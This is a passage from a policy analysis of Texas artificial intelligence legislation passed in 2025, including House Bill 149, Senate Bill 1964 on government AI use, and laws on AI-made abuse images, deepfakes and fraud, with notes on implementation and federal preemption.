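House Bill 1709 would have done much to protect a job applicant whom a company rejected solely because of a résumé-scoring tool. The tool would have counted as high-risk because the bill's list of consequential decisions included employment and the score alone decided the outcome. The company would have had to examine the tool every year for risks of discrimination. The applicant could have asked the company to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, and could have appealed if the rejection harmed her "health, safety, or fundamental rights". But the bill did not specify who would hear an appeal. It also required notice only for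 systems intended to interact with consumers, and a résumé scorer may never interact with the applicant.

A conflict in the drafting of Capriglione's bill might have left job applicants without the rights it gave consumers. His definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". If applying for a job is an employment context, the bill listed employment decisions but excluded most of the people they affect. A court could have avoided that result by applying the exclusion only to people already doing a job. The fall draft covered every Texas resident, but it used the older Texas definition of AI, which might not include a scoring tool that never changes.

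The enacted law does not require the company to tell the applicant about the tool or explain the rejection, and it gives her no right to appeal or sue. The attorney general could take up her case only if the developer or the company intended to discriminate unlawfully. If the tool had learned from past hiring to mark down older applicants without anyone intending it, there would be no violation of the act.

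The act gives her none of what Scherer asked for. Even her access to the attorney general's complaint website is uncertain, because the act provides the site for consumers and keeps the same exclusion. She may still have a claim under older employment-discrimination law, but she would first have to find out that an algorithm had rejected her.

### Links to the May 2024 report

The official analyses of House Bill 149 cite the select committee by name for the view that Texas has an opportunity to set standards for responsible AI. They also report that witnesses before the select committee and the House committee that handled the bill were concerned that unchecked AI may compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make harmful errors. The Texas Legislature's analyses of the House-passed bill and the Senate substitute repeat the House committee's wording, so the three citations amount to one statement.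 It shows that the bill's backers used the select committee's work to justify the bill, but it does not mention the May report or any particular recommendation.

Two members of the select committee, Capriglione and Angelia Orr, also authored the bill that the House passed, together with Button and other colleagues.

The enacted act defines AI as "any machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. This wording is close to the OECD definition that the committee had reprinted, so it seems at first to be a more specific link between the report and the act.

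The earlier versions make it unlikely that the report was the direct source of the bill's OECD-style definition. In the fall of 2024, months after the report, Capriglione used the older Texas definition. In House Bill 1709 and the first version of House Bill 149, he switched to one covering machine learning that trains statistical models on data to do tasks normally associated with human intelligence or perception. The House committee kept that wording in April 2025. The OECD-style definition was in the bill by the time of the Senate substitute in May, a year after the report. The select committee had noted that newer laws in other states already used the OECD's version, so the drafters could easily have taken it from one of those.

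The report and the later legislation also both drew on NIST's profile on generative AI. The select committee had reprinted the list of risks from a draft of the profile. House Bill 1709 would have required developers to report how their systems performed on the profile's measures. Under the enacted law, a company that substantially follows the profile, or another recognized framework, is not liable for a violation it discovers through its own internal review. The profile was a national reference that any drafter might have used, so this overlap too is weak evidence of the report's influence.

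### Federal preemption

While the Texas House was voting on the final text, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in a federal budget bill. Abbott wrote in his signing message that he signed the act because it was unclear "what federal law may ultimately say". If Congress did prohibit enforcement, he would instruct state agencies to protect the state's federal funding, and he was prepared to stop enforcing the act to do so.

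The U.S. Senate removed the ban from the budget bill on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the U.S. attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the Texas act took effect on January 1, 2026.

### Enforcement, the council and the sandbox

The attorney general must notify a company of a suspected violation and wait 60 days before suing, so no lawsuit under the act was possible before March 2026. If the company corrects the violation within that time, documents the correction and changes its policies where necessary, the attorney general cannot sue. The act also presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", a phrase left over from House Bill 1709, although the chapter no longer requires reasonable care.

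Under the act, the attorney general can demand information about an AI system only after receiving a complaint through the attorney general's website. The complaint form was not due until September 1, 2026, so the attorney general could have lacked that power for the law's first eight months.

In a case about a chatbot that encouraged a user's suicide, the state would also have to show that the company developed or deployed the chatbot in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm. Showing that the company was careless about safety or put growth first would not be enough. The state may have an easier case under its older law on deceptive trade practices if the company misled people about the chatbot's safety. The House committee removed a ban on using AI for deceptive trade practices from Capriglione's first version of House Bill 149, but the state can still use the older law.

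The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council has seven public members. The governor appoints three, and the lieutenant governor and the Speaker appoint two each. The council studies AI regulation, makes recommendations to the Legislature and trains state and local officials. It can also examine whether technology companies have undue influence over regulators or use AI to censor people. The first two versions would have let the council set standards for ethical AI by rule, but the final act forbids it to issue any binding rule or guidance.

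The sandbox's purpose also changed. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product for a limited time without meeting all the usual rules. House Bill 1709 would have exempted participants from the bill's own duties while they developed and tested a system. The enacted version lets the Department of Information Resources and the relevant regulator approve tests of up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, without the license or registration that other Texas laws require. Participants must report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback, and they remain subject to all the act's bans.

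The act sets no deadline for appointing the council or opening the sandbox. DIR's duty to create the sandbox also falls under the funding clause, so the department can postpone it in any year the Legislature has not specifically funded it.

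## The other bills on state agencies, child abuse images, elections and fraud

Besides a statewide framework, the select committee expected a series of single-subject bills, and legislators passed several in 2025. Three of them govern how state agencies and local governments use AI. Others deal with AI-made images of child abuse, sexual deepfakes and scams, all harms that witnesses described in April 2024. A bill on election deepfakes failed. The May 2024 report had no recommendations on how agencies should choose or buy AI, so it is an unlikely source for the three bills on government use. It overlaps much more with the bills on abuse images, deepfakes and scams, but those harms were widely known by 2024, so legislators could have learned of them elsewhere.

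### Government decisions under Senate Bill 1964

Senator Tan Parker, who had co-chaired the AI Advisory Council with Capriglione, filed Senate Bill 1964 on March 5, 2025, and it took effect on September 1. *S.B. No. 1964* sets its strictest rules for heightened scrutiny systems, meaning AI intended to make a consequential decision by itself or to be a controlling factor in one. A consequential decision significantly affects whether a person gets a government service, or on what terms. An AI output is a controlling factor if officials rely on it without meaningful human consideration, or if it could change the outcome.

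The act exempts AI intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, prepare an assessment, or detect patterns in past decisions. These exemptions closely follow a list in the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

An agency's AI system that rejects benefit applications by itself is clearly a heightened scrutiny system. One that flags doubtful applications for a caseworker is harder to classify, because a flag could change the outcome but the agency could call flagging a preparatory task. If that argument succeeds, the strictest rules won't apply to the system. The act may also do little to meet Lieutenant Stone's request for limits on police systems that make decisions without human oversight, since an arrest based on a face-recognition match is not obviously a decision about access to a service.

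The main duties are:

- **Inventories.** Every two years, each state agency must list its AI systems for DIR, with the purpose of each and the measures taken against its risks. Local governments must review their heightened scrutiny systems and give DIR the results if it asks.
- **Ethics code.** DIR must write a code on subjects such as human oversight, fairness, privacy and redress, in line with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary federal guide. State agencies and local governments must adopt it.
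- **Minimum standards.** DIR must also set standards for heightened scrutiny systems. These must require an assessment of security, performance and transparency before a system goes into use and whenever it changes materially.
- **Impact assessments.** The agency or its vendor must assess each heightened scrutiny system's limitations and its risk of unlawful harm to members of legally protected groups. The assessments are confidential.
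- **Notices.** Agencies and local governments must post a standard notice about any AI system that the public uses directly or that is a controlling factor in a consequential decision. It must describe the system and its data sources.

A vendor that breaks the rules risks losing its contract. The attorney general first notifies the vendor, which has 30 days to fix the problem. The agency must then warn the vendor that it intends to void the contract, and the vendor gets another 30 days. If DIR finds that a vendor has lost more than one contract this way, the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, may bar it from state work. The act sets no fines. The attorney general can ask a court to stop an agency's violation.

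A person who is denied a benefit has more protection under this act than the rejected job applicant has under House Bill 149. The notice should tell her that the agency uses AI. She can complain through the attorney general's website and ask DIR for an explanation, and she doesn't have to show intent to discriminate. But the act gives her no right to have a human reconsider the decision.

### How legislators changed the bill

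Parker's *S.B. No. 1964*, as filed in the Texas Legislature, defined an AI output as a controlling factor only if it was both the principal basis for a decision and capable of altering it. "Principal basis" meant that no person had meaningfully considered the output, so an agency could have avoided the strictest rules by having an official review each case. Under the enacted version, either condition is enough. This is the most important improvement to the bill, because officials often review software recommendations and then follow them.

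Other changes weakened the bill. Parker had wanted an impact assessment of every AI system twice a year. The enacted version requires one only for heightened scrutiny systems and sets no interval, although DIR's standards partly make up for this by requiring an assessment after each material change.

The House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, which Capriglione chaired, limited the assessments to heightened scrutiny systems. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.S.B. 1964*, the committee's substitute also removed a requirement that vendors tell members of the public when they are dealing with AI. This changes little, because the agency must still tell them. The committee also let local governments withhold their reviews unless DIR requests them. DIR therefore has to know which governments to ask, but the act does not require them to send it a list of their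 systems.

A later change lets public hospitals and academic medical centers replace the notice with a general statement in their consent forms that they may use AI in treatment. A patient would not learn from that statement which system the provider used or for what purpose.

Parker's bill may be a closer source for the definition of AI in House Bill 149. It used wording like the OECD's when he filed it, well before similar wording appeared in the Senate substitute for House Bill 149. The Senate Business and Commerce Committee handled both bills.

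### The Senate report and the AI Advisory Council

Senate Bill 1964 covers much of what the Senate Business and Commerce Committee had recommended three months before Parker filed it, but only for government:

| Senate committee's recommendation, December 2024 | Senate Bill 1964 |
|---|---|
| An ethical code for state agencies | Required, and extended to local governments |
| DIR standards for certifying the AI that agencies contract for | Minimum standards, but no certification of systems |
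| A published report from each agency every two years | An inventory every two years, with no duty to publish it |
| Disclosure of when and how deployers use AI | Disclosure and a standard notice |
| Bias audits in critical sectors, possibly public | Confidential assessments of heightened scrutiny systems |
| Appeal and human review | A complaint and a request for an explanation |

The same committee approved a substitute for the bill 11–0 on April 22, according to the Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for S.B. No. 1964* (2025). But no official statement connects the bill to the committee's report. In his statement of intent, reprinted in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis S.B. 1964* (2025), Parker cites gaps in existing law and mentions neither chamber's study.

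The AI Advisory Council is an equally plausible source. Capriglione had told stakeholders that rules for government would come from the council, and the council's other co-chair then wrote them. Under House Bill 2060, the council was also to consider whether the state needed a code of ethics. Without a copy of the council's report, it is impossible to tell which provisions it recommended.

The act creates another advisory body, the Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board. The governor or a designee appoints all eight members, six from state agencies and two from the public with expertise in technology. Unlike the old council, the board has no seats reserved for experts in ethics or constitutional rights. Its duties also lean toward adopting AI. It must look for ways to reduce paperwork with AI and to speed up purchasing, and it must recommend the repeal of rules that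 restrict innovation.

The Senate passed the bill 31–0 on April 28. The House passed an amended version 104–6 on May 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30–1 two days later. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Parker said that following NIST's framework would help avoid a national patchwork of rules. Soto of TechNet had made a similar argument to the select committee.

Texas Policy Research's *SB 1964* recommended a no vote, citing free enterprise and limited government. The group's *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI* warned against a "top-down AI bureaucracy" and called for strong limits on executive power. The governor's control of the board gives that objection some force, but the board can only advise. Most of the act limits what executive agencies may do with AI, as the group said it wanted.

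### An AI division and training for staff

Capriglione's *H.B. No. 2818* requires DIR to set up an AI division that helps agencies use generative AI to modernize or replace outdated computer systems. The division can do the work itself or hire a vendor. If it hires one, the vendor's AI must do most of the work, though the act does not specify how to measure that.

For each finished project, the division must report how much time and money AI saved compared with traditional methods. These reports are a weak check, because the act does not mention errors, security flaws or abandoned projects, but Texas Policy Research overlooked them when it complained that the bill had no built-in accountability. The House passed the bill 111–14, and the Senate passed an amended version 30–1. The House then accepted the Senate's changes by a narrower 105–32.

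The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3512*, Capriglione's other bill on government, requires annual AI training for state employees who use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties, for the elected and appointed officers of state agencies, and for similar local employees and officials. In school districts, only the cybersecurity coordinator must take it annually. Each year DIR must certify at least five courses, which must explain how AI relates to an employee's work and teach good practice in using it.

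A local government that receives a grant from the governor's criminal justice division and does not complete the required training must pay back the full amount and cannot get another grant for two years.

The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis H.B. 3512* cites the Texas Tribune, not the select committee, for the bill's background. The Tribune reported that more than a third of state agencies were using AI, and the analysis adds that many people do not know how to use it accurately. Matthew Lease had recommended worker training to the select committee, but his recommendation and the bill have only that subject in common.

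The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) estimated that Senate Bill 1964 would cost about $7.3 million through August 2027 and require ten new employees at DIR. Of that money, $4 million was for the technology to run a sandbox where agencies can test vendors' AI. Only one of the ten employees would handle complaints and explanations.

For House Bill 2818, the Legislative Budget Board estimated $8.1 million over the same period and nine employees. The combined cost may be lower than the sum of the two estimates, because both include $3 million for the same kinds of work, such as testing models and cleaning data, and both acts require DIR to coordinate its AI programs. The board expected no significant state cost from House Bill 3512. None of these estimates is an appropriation, so they do not show how much DIR received.

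### What DIR has issued

DIR's board adopted the ethics code and the minimum standards in February 2026, five months after Senate Bill 1964 took effect. GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work* reported on the department's progress at a board meeting that May:

- DIR had received 87 applications from training programs, certified 57 and rejected 21. It had also published a free course of its own.
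- It had issued a template for the public notices, called AI System Facts.
- It had added questions to its 2026 review of state agencies about whether their software uses AI, whether any of it needs heightened scrutiny, and how they reduce the risks. Every agency took part, and DIR expected to finish a report in the fall.
- It expected agencies to adopt their own AI ethics policies by August.

Agencies do not have to send their completed notices to DIR for review, so an agency could post a vague or incomplete notice without DIR finding out unless someone complained. The review of agencies is more promising. If DIR publishes the results, the public could learn how many systems influence decisions about government services, which the 2024 inventories did not have to include.

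The act also required DIR to report to the Legislature on the sandbox, and the attorney general to report on complaints and enforcement, both by November 30, 2026. The reports should provide the first official evidence of whether people use the complaint system and what happens when they do.

### AI-made images of child abuse

Stone had described to the select committee a gap in the law on AI-made pictures of children who do not exist, and Senate Bill 20 closed much of it. The bill made it a crime to possess or promote obscene visual material that appears to show a child, whether the image shows a real child, is a cartoon or was made by an AI program. Prosecutors no longer need to identify a victim, which is the change Stone wanted. Senate Bill 1621 revised the existing child pornography offenses to cover computer-generated children as well as real ones.

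The offense in Senate Bill 20 applies only to obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect. This requirement gives prosecutors more to prove but makes the offense easier to defend in court. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography, partly because no real child was harmed in making it and the ban also covered material that was not obscene.

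These laws match Stone's testimony more closely than any other 2025 laws match a witness's request, but they are more likely to have come from the Senate than from the House report. On April 11, 2024, more than two weeks before Stone testified, Lieutenant Governor Patrick told a Senate committee to study AI and child exploitation. He later made Senate Bill 20 one of his priority bills.

The law firm Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* describes House Bill 581 as governing the use of AI to create artificial sexual material harmful to minors.

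### Election deepfakes

Andrew Cates had asked the select committee to extend the 2019 ban on election deepfakes from videos to photos, sound and text, and to make violations a felony. Dade Phelan, by then no longer Speaker, proposed a milder measure in House Bill 366. It would have required a disclosure on political advertising that used altered images, audio or video to show something that had not happened, and made omitting the disclosure a misdemeanor.

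The bill was closer to Nate Persily's recommendation to label AI-made political content than to anything Cates proposed. A label lets voters see an advertisement and judge it for themselves, and it avoids the problem of proving intent to deceive.

Opponents in the House argued that the bill could send people to jail for political memes. The bill targeted candidates, political committees and others who paid for political advertising, so sharing a joke online for free would not normally have broken it. The objection was stronger for small groups that buy obviously satirical ads, because they could have faced a criminal charge over a missing label. A civil fine would have addressed much of that concern.

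The House passed the bill, but the Senate never voted on it, so it is hard to know whether senators shared the free-speech objections or had other priorities.

House Bill 366 has the strongest personal link to the select committee of any of these bills, because Phelan, who wrote it, also created the committee. But he had also been the target of the doctored mailing that Cates discussed with the committee's members, which gave him reason enough to write the bill even without the report.

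The gap it addressed remains. In *Ken Paxton put out an AI-generated attack ad*, Asch (2026) reported on September 11, 2026, that political candidates were increasingly using AI to depict their opponents in ads. The general election was then 53 days away, and the 2019 law covers only videos published or distributed in the last 30 days before an election.

### Intimate deepfakes and fraud

In 2025 the Legislature extended the offense of making sexual deepfake videos to still images, as Stone had wanted. Senate Bill 441 expanded criminal and civil liability for sexually explicit deepfakes, and House Bill 3133 deals with their removal from social media. Removal can matter more to a victim than prosecution, because an image can keep spreading while the police look for whoever made it.

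Lucas Hansen had wanted a law against deepfakes made without the subject's consent, and preferred civil suits to criminal penalties. The Legislature used both but did not go as far as he wanted. A deepfake that is not sexual, fraudulent or meant to influence an election may still be legal.

Senate Bill 2373 addresses the kind of scam Hansen demonstrated using Capriglione's LinkedIn page. It makes financial exploitation through AI-generated media or phishing a crime and lets victims sue. Lawsuits will help only victims who can find the scammer, and many scammers hide their identities or work from abroad. Hansen suggested making fraud more expensive, for instance through watermarks, which does not depend on catching anyone, but the bill did not adopt this idea.

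The bills on both subjects are linked to the select committee by topic. The original law on sexual deepfakes predated the hearing by a year, so extending it was a natural next step.

### The 2027 session

The House's interim charges of March 2026 included monitoring how the new AI laws are working. Any resulting recommendations will go to a House that Democrats take over when the session convenes in January, while Republicans keep control of the Senate (Cobler, 2026, *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*). A new bill on election deepfakes would therefore face a Senate under the same party that let House Bill 366 die. Members began filing bills on November 9, 2026, but it is not yet clear which of those bills deal with AI.
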